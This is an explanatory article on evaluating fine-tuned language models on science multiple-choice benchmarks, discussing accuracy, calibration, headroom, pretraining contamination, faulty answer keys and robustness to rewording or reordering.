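# Testing language models on science questions harder than their training set: accuracy and calibration across subjects

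## The question sets and the two things measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice exam questions because a computer can mark the answers without anyone judging the wording. In one common experiment, researchers train an existing model further on a few thousand easy science questions, then test it on questions that are harder, more specialised or differently worded.

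The team usually reports accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely the probabilities the model attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right. Neither determines the other. On a harder exam, accuracy can fall while the probabilities stay as high as before, and the resulting gap can differ between chemistry and biology for the same model.

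### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After reading a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To ask a multiple-choice question, the tester writes out the question and its lettered options, then ends the prompt with "Answer:". In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

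*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that is common in work on fine-tuning, which is to keep only the answer letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model puts 0.42 on A, 0.12 on B, 0.04 on C and 0.02 on D, with the other 0.40 spread over tokens that are not answers. The four letters total 0.60, so A's rescaled probability is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. The model's answer is A, and its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the answer it chooses, is 70%.

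### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, to give as much probability as possible to the letter of the correct answer to each exam question.

Changing all 7 billion weights is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that has become standard. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original matrix W0 as it is and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

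W = W0 + BA

If W0 has n rows and d columns, then B is n by r and A is r by d, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. Training therefore adjusts r(n + d) numbers instead of the n × d that full fine-tuning would adjust. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the original. After training, the engineer can multiply B by A, add the result to W0 and run the model at its original speed. A and B together are the LoRA adapter. Using LoRA with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

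A typical attention matrix in Llama-2-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Yang and colleagues adapted two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which takes 4,194,304 adapter weights. They also adapted the output layer, which turns 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,000 tokens, and this adds 288,768, for a total of 4,483,072. Samplawski and colleagues list the same figure, 4.483 million, but Yang and colleagues give roughly 6 million, which does not match this calculation. Either figure is less than 0.1% of the model's weights.

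Fine-tuning on a few thousand school questions will not add much to what the model can recall about chemistry, but it can change the model's probabilities a good deal. Yang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of four questions each, so a set of 5,000 questions passes through the model about eight times. Once the model gets a training question right, its training score on that question can improve only if the probability of the correct letter moves closer to 100%. This helps explain why fine-tuned models often become overconfident, especially, as Yang and colleagues note, when the training set is small.

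Test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions are in-distribution. Test questions that differ from them in difficulty, subject or wording are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The same exam can be in-distribution for one model and OOD for another, depending on which questions each was fine-tuned on. The terms refer only to fine-tuning, and the web text used to train the original model may well have included similar questions, or even the same ones.

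### School science: OpenBookQA and ARC

The usual training set is OpenBookQA, introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018). The researchers built it from 1,326 elementary science facts. They showed a paid online worker one fact, such as that metal conducts heat, and asked for a question that combines it with a piece of common knowledge. One of the resulting questions is "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?", with the options new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy and a cotton hat. They kept a question only if two simple programs failed to answer it and at least four out of five other workers answered it correctly.

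Mihaylov and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the set at close to 92%. This estimate is biased upward because it uses the same five answers per question that were used to select the questions, and every question kept had at least four correct answers. Still, most adults can answer these questions.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of questions that examiners wrote for school tests. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) collected 7,787 of them from US grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages 8 to 13) and tried two simple programs on them. One program searched a large body of web text for a sentence that stated the answer. The other measured how often words from the question occur near words from each option. Questions that both programs answered incorrectly became ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy.

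ARC-Easy includes the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" because many sentences on the web contain both "barometer" and the answer, "pressure". The question "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is in ARC-Challenge because "mineral" appears far more often near "hardness", a wrong option, than near "luster", the right answer.

The name "Challenge" can mislead, because ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy cover the same school years. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of ARC-Challenge and 41.2% of ARC-Easy, and the other grades match almost as closely. The sets differ in how well two simple programs from 2018 answered the questions.

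### College science: MMLU, and what "larger shift" means

Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination, which US universities use in admissions. The science subjects include biology, chemistry and physics, each at high-school and college level.

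One example is a college physics question about two wires of the same metal joined end to end. One has length 2L and cross-section A, and the other has length L and cross-section 2A. The free end of the long wire is at 8 volts and the free end of the short wire is at 1 volt. What is the potential at the junction? The long wire has four times the resistance of the short one, so it takes four fifths of the 7-volt drop, or 5.6 volts, and the junction is at 2.4 volts. The solver has to know a rule and apply it rather than look up the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 was weakest on calculation-heavy subjects like this one. In college chemistry it scored 26%, about what guessing would give.

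MMLU also contains some faulty questions, so Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) switched to a corrected version, MMLU-Redux 2.0, in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Scores from different papers therefore do not always come from the same questions.

Papers on fine-tuning commonly train on OpenBookQA and call ARC the "smaller" distribution shift and a handful of MMLU subjects the "larger" one, labels that go back to Yang and colleagues. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) uses chemistry and physics as its larger shift, while *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses computer science, engineering, law and health. In most of this literature, a "larger shift" in science means college-level MMLU questions, with only about 100 each for chemistry and physics. Good results on a larger shift therefore don't show that a method copes with doctoral-level science, which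 has to be tested with GPQA or SuperGPQA.

### Graduate science and beyond: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Rein and colleagues designed GPQA so that a web search would not be enough to answer its questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions. Two groups then tried to answer them: experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the same field, and skilled non-experts from other fields. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding answers they later recognised as clear mistakes. The non-experts scored 34%, with full web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing would have given 25%.

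GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. The 65% expert accuracy applies only to the full set, since the checkers' accuracy on Diamond is 100% by construction. Diamond is harder for non-experts than the full set, and it has fewer wrong answer keys because two independent experts would seldom both agree with a wrong key.

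*SuperGPQA* (2025), published by the research group M-A-P, is much bigger, with 26,529 questions in 285 graduate disciplines. Experts chose the sources, mostly textbooks and problem collections, and students turned the problems into multiple-choice questions. Language models then flagged suspicious questions for experts to review. Several exercise websites had wrong solutions, and leading models reproduced the same wrong answers and reasoning. The checkers came to treat a question as suspect whenever several models agreed on one incorrect option.

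The questions have 9.67 options on average, so guessing gets about 10% of them right. A model with no idea of the answer should be about 10% confident on a ten-option question, compared with about 25% on a four-option one.

SuperGPQA is also large enough to test a single science in some detail. It has 1,769 chemistry questions, from analytical chemistry to radiochemistry, compared with about 100 in MMLU college chemistry. It also has 2,845 physics questions and 1,120 biology questions. About two thirds of its science questions need calculation or formal reasoning. The "graduate-level" label slightly overstates their difficulty, since the dataset's own ratings class 15.2% of them as easy.

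Humanity's Last Exam is at the hardest end of the range. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. Only 24%, or about 600 questions, are multiple-choice. If that share holds within chemistry, the set has about 40 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch. This presumably also explains some of the overconfidence, because selecting questions that models get wrong includes those they get wrong with high confidence.

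| Set | Level | Questions | Options | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Elementary school | 5,957 (4,957 for training, 500 for testing) | 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | Grades 3 to 9 | 5,197 (2,376 for testing) | Usually 4 | About 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Grades 3 to 9 | 2,590 (1,172 for testing) | Usually 4 | About 25% |
| MMLU college chemistry, college physics | Undergraduate | About 100 each for testing | 4 | 25% |
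| GPQA | Graduate | 448 | 4 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate | 198 | 4 | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate | 26,529 (1,769 in chemistry) | 9.67 on average | About 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice part | Specialist | About 600 of 2,500 | 5 or more | At most 20% |

Some papers test on fewer questions than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues used the public validation questions as their test set, so they tested on only 570 easy and 299 challenge questions from ARC.

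### Accuracy and calibration

Suppose two models each answer 70 of the same 100 chemistry questions correctly, but the first is 70% confident in every answer and the second is 95% confident. Both have an accuracy of 70%. The first is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy. The second is overconfident, with a confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) of 25 points. If it were 50% confident in every answer and still got 70 right, it would be underconfident by 20 points.

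Suppose a chemist has to decide which of these answers to use unchecked. If checking an answer costs $10 and acting on a wrong one costs $100, it is worth checking any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which means any answer given with less than 90% confidence. With the first model, the chemist checks all 100 answers and spends $1,000. The second model gives every answer with more than 90% confidence, so the chemist checks none and expects about five errors, or $500 in losses. Thirty answers are actually wrong, and the losses are $3,000. The two models are equally accurate on chemistry, but the second costs three times as much to use because its probabilities are wrong.

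Real models can have the same accuracy but different calibration. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on OpenBookQA and tested it on held-out questions from the same set. It got 69.5% right, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 20.9 percentage points on average. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the option scores by one fitted number without changing their ranking. Accuracy stayed at 69.5%, and the average gap fell to 5.6 points.

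Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so a single confident mistake is weak evidence about it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-3, asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on about one in forty of the answers it gives at that confidence. In some subjects, GPT-3's average confidence and its accuracy were as much as 24 percentage points apart, which is better evidence that it is poorly calibrated.

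To be useful, a well-calibrated model also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The model that is 70% confident in everything and gets 70 of 100 answers right is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the chemist find the 30 wrong ones.

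## Choosing the training set and the harder test sets

The usual design is to train on OpenBookQA and test on ARC and a few MMLU subjects. However, a recent model may have been able to answer most ARC questions correctly before fine-tuning, in which case its ARC score is weak evidence of what the fine-tuning did.

### Where the standard design came from

Yang and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 to test Laplace-LoRA, a Bayesian method for making fine-tuned models less overconfident. The method replaces the single set of adapter weights with a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions. The team chose ARC for the smaller shift because its questions resemble OpenBookQA's, and MMLU's computer science, engineering, law and health questions for the larger shift.

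Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned with an ordinary LoRA adapter and no correction to its confidence, scored 78.7% on OpenBookQA, 77.7% on ARC-Easy and 67.9% on ARC-Challenge. On the MMLU subjects it scored between 37.4% (law) and 48.3% (health). The labels "smaller" and "larger" therefore matched the fall in its accuracy quite well.

Later researchers kept the design but changed the subjects. In 2024, researchers switched to college chemistry and physics, which suit a test of science better than law does. Samplawski and colleagues used the same two subjects in their 2025 paper, with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, by Samplawski and colleagues (June 2026), uses biology, chemistry, physics, computer science and mathematics from the corrected MMLU-Redux 2.0. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), instead uses business, culture, history and psychology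 for testing.

The labels fit newer models less well. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama3-8B scored 79.1% on ARC-Challenge after plain fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. On the "larger shift" subjects it scored 79.2% in business, 79.5% in culture, 77.6% in history and 73.5% in psychology, so business and culture were no harder for it than ARC-Challenge. Qwen2.5-7B did better on ARC-Easy (95.6%) than on OpenBookQA itself (92.3%). Anyone who needs a harder test set has to check that it is harder for the model they are testing.

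### Headroom

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues call the standard design a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar questions, mainly because the datasets have little headroom (room for fine-tuning to improve on the original model). The table gives their measurements for Qwen3 models with about 8 billion weights, before and after plain fine-tuning on each dataset's own training questions.

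| Dataset | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science, four options | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Winogrande-small | Choosing which of two names fills a blank | 51.1% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Logic | Working out whether a circuit's output is true or false | 38.7% | 84.2% |
| SLAKE | Yes-or-no questions about medical scans | 78.9% | 89.2% |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | Matching a plot to one of four equations | 67.3% | 96.6% |
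| MathVerse | Mathematics problems with diagrams, four options | 50.2% | 51.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning added 0.6 points, or about seven of the 1,172 test questions. That is less than the sampling error, which is about 0.8 points for a score near 91%. Samplawski and colleagues found much the same on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. If training on ARC's own questions adds almost nothing, training on OpenBookQA is unlikely to add much more. A 91% score on ARC-Challenge after training on OpenBookQA therefore mostly reflects the original Qwen3's ability.

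The evidence on MMLU is less direct because the paper's MMLU results don't include the original models. They do show that accuracy depends far more on the model than on the fine-tuning method. After plain fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) answered 48.7% of the biology questions correctly and the largest (14 billion) answered 87.8%. At each size, the nine fine-tuning methods differed by only 4 to 7 points. Every model trained on the same questions, so most of the 39-point gap between the smallest and largest models must come from what they could already do before fine-tuning.

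Low headroom can also have a different cause. On MathVerse, the original model answered only half the questions correctly, and training barely helped. Samplawski and colleagues attribute this to the model lacking the necessary knowledge and the training set being too weak to supply it. The gains on MathVerse and ARC-Challenge are similarly small, so the starting score is needed to distinguish the two cases.

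Large gains also need careful interpretation. Circuit Logic questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The original model scored 38.7%, so the first 11 points of its 45-point gain only bring it up to chance. Some of that improvement may come from learning to read the circuit drawings or to answer in the expected format.

Headroom also depends on the model. Qwen3-0.6B reaches only 60.1% on ARC-Challenge even after training on it, so the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to a smaller or older one.

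### What a test without headroom can still measure

A reasonable reply to this criticism is that, although the ARC questions may be familiar to the original model, the adapter never trained on them, and the researchers fitted any corrections to OpenBookQA instead. The researchers can use the ARC questions to test whether fine-tuning damages the model's probabilities even if accuracy doesn't change.

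On MathVerse, fine-tuning changed accuracy by only 1.1 points but made the model's probabilities much worse. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average negative log of the probability given to the correct option, rose from 1.749 to 4.757. This means the geometric mean of that probability fell from about 17% to less than 1%. The test questions came from the same source as the training set, so this result supports only part of the reply.

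Wang and colleagues sorted OpenBookQA's training questions into "known" and "unknown" according to whether Llama3-8B could already answer them over repeated attempts. They built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known, and fine-tuned the model on each. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and also on ARC-Challenge and the mathematics problems in MathQA. Replacing even one fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse.

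When the training set had only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions the two rose together. This suggests that having little room to improve on the training set is itself a cause of poor calibration. A model that can already answer nine tenths of OpenBookQA has little to learn from it except greater confidence, which carries over to other exams.

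Reporting the share of training questions that the original model already answers correctly lets readers judge how much overconfidence to expect. This is safer than deleting those questions from the training set. When Wang and colleagues removed 25% of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but worsened on OpenBookQA.

So the reply holds for calibration in general but is much weaker for ARC, because ARC often behaves as if it were in-distribution. One way to check is to compare a model trained on OpenBookQA with the same model trained on ARC's own questions. If the shift matters, the model trained on OpenBookQA should do worse on ARC. The figures below come from Yang and colleagues for Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues for Llama3-8B, and Samplawski and colleagues' 2025 paper for Qwen2.5-7B, all with plain fine-tuning. The last two columns give the expected calibration error (ECE), the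 average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, trained on OpenBookQA | Accuracy, trained on the same ARC set | ECE, trained on OpenBookQA | ECE, trained on the same ARC set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 84.7% | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 66.3% | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 81.4% | 18.0 | 16.5 |
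| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 95.6% | 95.6% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 89.5% | 7.7 | 10.1 |

The shift clearly hurts only Llama-2-7B on ARC-Easy, where accuracy falls by 7 points. It does not hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which is better calibrated on ARC-Challenge after training on OpenBookQA and slightly more accurate, though the accuracy difference is about four of roughly 300 questions. Qwen2.5-7B's ARC results therefore don't measure the difficulty of moving to unfamiliar questions.

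The MMLU subjects make a better test. For example, after temperature scaling fitted on OpenBookQA, Qwen3-8B has an ECE of 3.3 points on OpenBookQA but 16.9 on physics. Testing only on OpenBookQA would miss this calibration failure.

### The size of the training set

The small number of training questions in ARC-Challenge probably explains much of why a model can be worse calibrated on ARC-Challenge after training on it. Yang and colleagues measured these Llama-2-7B results after 5,000 steps of four questions each, and Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for the same number of steps. That comes to 20,000 questions, counting repeats. OpenBookQA has 4,957 training questions, so each one appears about four times. ARC-Challenge has 1,119, so each one appears about 18 times. Each repeat of a question the model already gets right raises its confidence further.

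Winogrande is useful here because its training sets come in several sizes, each containing the smaller ones, and all share one test set. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on four of these training sets, again for 5,000 steps with four questions per step.

| Training questions | Times each question is seen | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 74.1% | 24.1 |
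| 640 | 31 | 78.6% | 20.1 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 84.7% | 13.9 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 88.5% | 4.7 |

If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 98% or 99% for the first three rows and 93% for the last. With sets of up to 2,558 questions, the model's confidence seems to have stayed close to 100% on nearly every answer, and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose. Its confidence fell only with the largest set.

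The Bayesian adapters had their biggest advantage on the small training sets, and all the methods gave similar results on the largest one. The result of a comparison between methods can therefore depend on the amount of training data. When two training sets differ in size, it makes sense to match the number of times the model sees each question, or at least to report it.

### Scoring the original model first

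The simplest safeguard is to run the original model on every test set with the same prompt and answer letters. This adds little time because it requires no training, and even a typical training run in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* takes 5 to 20 minutes.

Suppose the original model gets 70% on a test set, the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA gets 72%, and a model fine-tuned on the test set's own training questions gets 85%. Fine-tuning on OpenBookQA then adds 2 points, compared with 15 from fine-tuning on the test set's own training questions. If only the 72% were reported, a reader could credit all of it to the fine-tuning. MMLU's chemistry and physics tests have no training questions in this design, so the equivalent of the 85% figure is usually missing there, but the original model's score is always available.

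The original model's probabilities should be recorded as well as its accuracy, because otherwise fine-tuning could be blamed for poor calibration that was already there. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had 91.2% accuracy and an NLL of 0.947 on ARC-Challenge. A model with the same accuracy that assigned 91.2% probability to every answer it chose, and split the rest evenly over the other three options, would have an NLL of about 0.39. Qwen3-8B was therefore already badly calibrated on these questions, and fine-tuning improved its NLL slightly, to 0.833.

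### Looking for test questions in the pretraining data

The original model may score high because it knows the science or because it saw the test questions during pretraining. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski et al.) lists such exposure as one likely reason for little room for improvement. It is a clear risk here, because MMLU's questions came from free websites and all of the older sets have been online for years.

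If the pretraining text is public, the usual way to check for contamination is to search it for long runs of words from each test question. A match on the question alone is weak evidence of a problem, while a match that includes the answer is much stronger evidence. The search will miss translations and paraphrases, so finding no matches doesn't prove that the test set is uncontaminated.

The next step is to score the matched and unmatched questions separately. Suppose 200 of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions have matches, and the model gets 97% of those right and 90% of the rest. Its overall score is 91.2%, and dropping the matched questions lowers it by just over one point. The effect on calibration can be more misleading, because a model that has memorised an answer is both certain and right. Memorised questions therefore make its high confidence look justified when it wouldn't be on new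 questions.

Developers of most leading models don't publish their pretraining text, so researchers can't search it directly for test questions. Questions with known wrong answer keys provide an indirect check. A model working from knowledge has no particular reason to prefer the wrong option given in the key. If it chooses that option far more often than the other wrong options, it has probably seen the key or the faulty source behind it. The SuperGPQA checkers noticed much the same pattern when leading models reproduced errors from exercise websites.

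Writing new questions avoids the problem. Samplawski and colleagues did this with SymbolicRegressionQA, for which a program generates an equation, plots it and adds three wrong equations as options. The program can produce a practically unlimited number of questions, and they are unlikely to be in pretraining data. This is harder in chemistry, where a program can vary the numbers in a calculation but can't easily come up with a new fact to test.

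### Checking the answer keys

Exam questions also contain mistakes, which affect measured calibration. If five out of 100 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, a model that answers all 100 correctly with 100% confidence will score 95% and appear overconfident by 5 percentage points.

The effect is smaller for weaker models. Suppose a model's true accuracy on four-option questions is *a*, and its wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options. On a question with a faulty key, it loses a mark whenever it is right, which happens with probability *a*. It gains an undeserved mark whenever it picks the option that the key wrongly names, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)/3. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, the false overconfidence is

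*e* × (*a* − (1 − *a*)/3) = *e* × (4*a* − 1)/3

With 5% of keys wrong, this comes to 5 points for a perfect model, 3 points for one that is right 70% of the time, and 0 points for one that guesses. A test set with a fixed number of errors will therefore make models look more overconfident as they get better. The formula fails when a model has learned the same mistake as the key, because the faulty questions then raise its score.

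Wrong answer keys affect NLL more. If the perfect model puts 99.9% on its answer and splits the remaining 0.1% evenly between the other three options, its loss on each question with a wrong key is about 8.0. With 5% of keys wrong, its NLL is about 0.40, which is worse than the 0.35 that the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B gets on OpenBookQA. If the held-out questions used for temperature scaling also have wrong keys, the fitting lowers even a perfect model's confidence towards 95%.

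Real error rates can be higher than 5%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a sample of MMLU questions rechecked by people, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. These errors include wrong answer keys, unclear questions and questions with several right answers. The error rate varies widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions checked had errors.

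Chemistry seems to be one of the subjects with many faulty questions. Every chemistry accuracy in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* is a multiple of 1/300, as expected from averaging four training runs on 75 questions. The same reasoning gives between 97 and 100 questions for each of the other four subjects. MMLU-Redux 2.0 has 100 questions per subject, so Samplawski and colleagues apparently left out a quarter of the chemistry questions, presumably because the checkers had marked them as faulty.

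Removing bad questions could change how the sciences compare. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% in both chemistry and physics on the uncorrected MMLU questions, while Qwen3-8B scored 71.3% in chemistry and 57.3% in physics on the corrected ones. If Qwen3-8B had also been tested on the 25 missing chemistry questions and done no better than guessing, its chemistry score would have been about 60%. The two sets of scores come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but most of chemistry's 14-point lead over physics could come from removing those questions.

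GPQA's expert checkers scored 74% once their clear mistakes were excluded, which is the best available guide to how many of its answer keys are wrong. The experts disagreed with the key in the other 26% of cases, but many of those disagreements will be mistakes that the experts never noticed, so the share of wrong keys is probably well below 26%.

Humanity's Last Exam has a more serious problem, because many of its chemistry and biology answers may be wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, compared the text-only questions in those subjects with the published literature and estimated that about 29% of the answers conflicted with it. A later review for the exam's organisers put the rate at about 18%. At either rate, a model that knew all the right answers would be marked wrong often enough to look badly overconfident in both subjects.

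This is partly because the organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. A question with a wrong answer key tends to pass that filter, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models' answers match 60% of the correct keys but only 5% of the wrong ones. The filter then keeps 380 questions with correct keys and about 48 with wrong keys, which raises the error rate from 5% to 11%.

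An audit of the answer key should start with a random sample of questions. Faulty keys are most likely among the questions that the model got wrong, but if only those were checked, corrections could only raise the model's score. Two specialists should answer each sampled question without seeing the key, then resolve any disagreement between their answers and the key. If six keys in a sample of 100 turn out to be wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. For a subject with only 100 questions, such as MMLU college chemistry, the audit should cover them all.

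## Separating a change of wording from a change of difficulty

After plain fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, Qwen3-8B gets 92.4% of that set's test questions right, but only 57.3% of the MMLU physics questions that Samplawski and colleagues used. The physics questions are harder, but they also cover a different subject, tend to be longer, and contain symbols and units that OpenBookQA's questions mostly lack. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 35-point drop. To find out which did, a tester has to change one and keep the rest the same.

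### The same circuit as a diagram and as a formula

The cleanest case is Circuit Logic, the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* task of working out a circuit's output from its inputs. The same circuit can appear as a diagram drawn with text characters or as a formula, without changing the logic or the answer. For example, the formula "(A and B) or not C" is true when A is true and B and C are false.

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned models on one form and tested them on both. The table gives their results for plain fine-tuning. In each cell, the first figure is for the form used in training and the second is for the other.

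| Model | Accuracy, trained on diagrams | ECE (points) | Accuracy, trained on formulas | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.1% → 83.1% | 2.4 → 9.2 | 84.8% → 62.5% | 3.1 → 12.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.8% → 78.4% | 2.0 → 14.3 | 84.6% → 60.6% | 2.5 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8% → 66.0% | 2.8 → 18.2 | 84.1% → 61.3% | 2.5 → 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% → 82.3% | 2.7 → 11.9 | 84.0% → 64.5% | 2.3 → 10.8 |

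Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy falls by one point from diagrams to formulas, which is about the sampling error on 1,000 test questions, but its ECE nearly quadruples. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the change of form did no harm. ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on the formulas.

In the other direction, Qwen3-0.6B's score of 62.5% probably reflects almost no success, because about 61.3% of the diagram questions seem to share the same answer. Qwen3-4B scored exactly 61.3% in all four training runs, as it would by always giving the more common answer, and the original Qwen3-8B scored 38.7%, as it would by always giving the less common one. Qwen3-0.6B therefore did about one point better than a model that always gives the more common answer. Such a model would have an ECE of zero if its confidence were always 61.3%, so a low ECE can't make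 up for a score like this.

The difference between the two directions may come from pretraining. Logical formulas are common in ordinary text and drawn circuits are rare, so a model that learns the task from diagrams can probably already read formulas, but one that learns it from formulas probably can't read diagrams. Qwen3-4B doesn't fit this explanation well, because it averaged only 66.0% on formulas after training on diagrams, and its score varied a lot between runs.

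### Rewording the question

Researchers usually ask another language model to paraphrase exam questions, because the questions don't come in two exactly equivalent forms. Navarro Carranza (2025) did this in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* with about 300 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Two openly available models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points for both models on both sets.

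Accuracy fell less in other paraphrase tests. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), Gemma3-12B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.7% to 55.5% with one kind of paraphrase and 54.3% with another, and Gemma3-4B's rose slightly with both. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain the disagreement, but faulty paraphrases may also contribute. Navarro Carranza checked some paraphrases by hand and found ones that added or left out information. If 5% of paraphrases made a question unanswerable, a model that had scored 90% would lose about 3 points from that alone.

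The widest test is in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of every question in six test sets, including ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU, and 34 models answered them. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. This count doesn't measure the size of the drops. Even a small drop puts a model among the 28, because each paraphrased score averages over thousands of questions and barely varies.

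Lunardi and colleagues also found that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which they take as support for the paraphrases' quality. Equal accuracy could also occur if both contained the same share of mistakes. Their instructions told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is awkward for exam questions that ask which option is *not* true. They left out GPQA because its questions are too technical to paraphrase reliably, so there is the least evidence on the hardest questions. Neither they nor Navarro Carranza measured calibration.

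Rewording the options is a different test, and it matters most when the tester scores the full text of each option instead of its letter. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) scored options by the probability the model assigned to their wording. For a model with a billion weights, rewording only the right answer raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. Part of both effects comes from the scoring method, which used the most probable version of each reworded answer. Choosing the best of several versions can only raise an option's score. The paper recommends rewording every option, which is a fairer comparison. Most papers on fine-tuning score only the letters, so this problem affects them less directly.

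### Reordering the options

Reordering the answer options leaves the question's wording unchanged. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested two small models on 300 questions each from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag, showing each question with the options in eight different orders. Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and Qwen3-1.7B on 55%.

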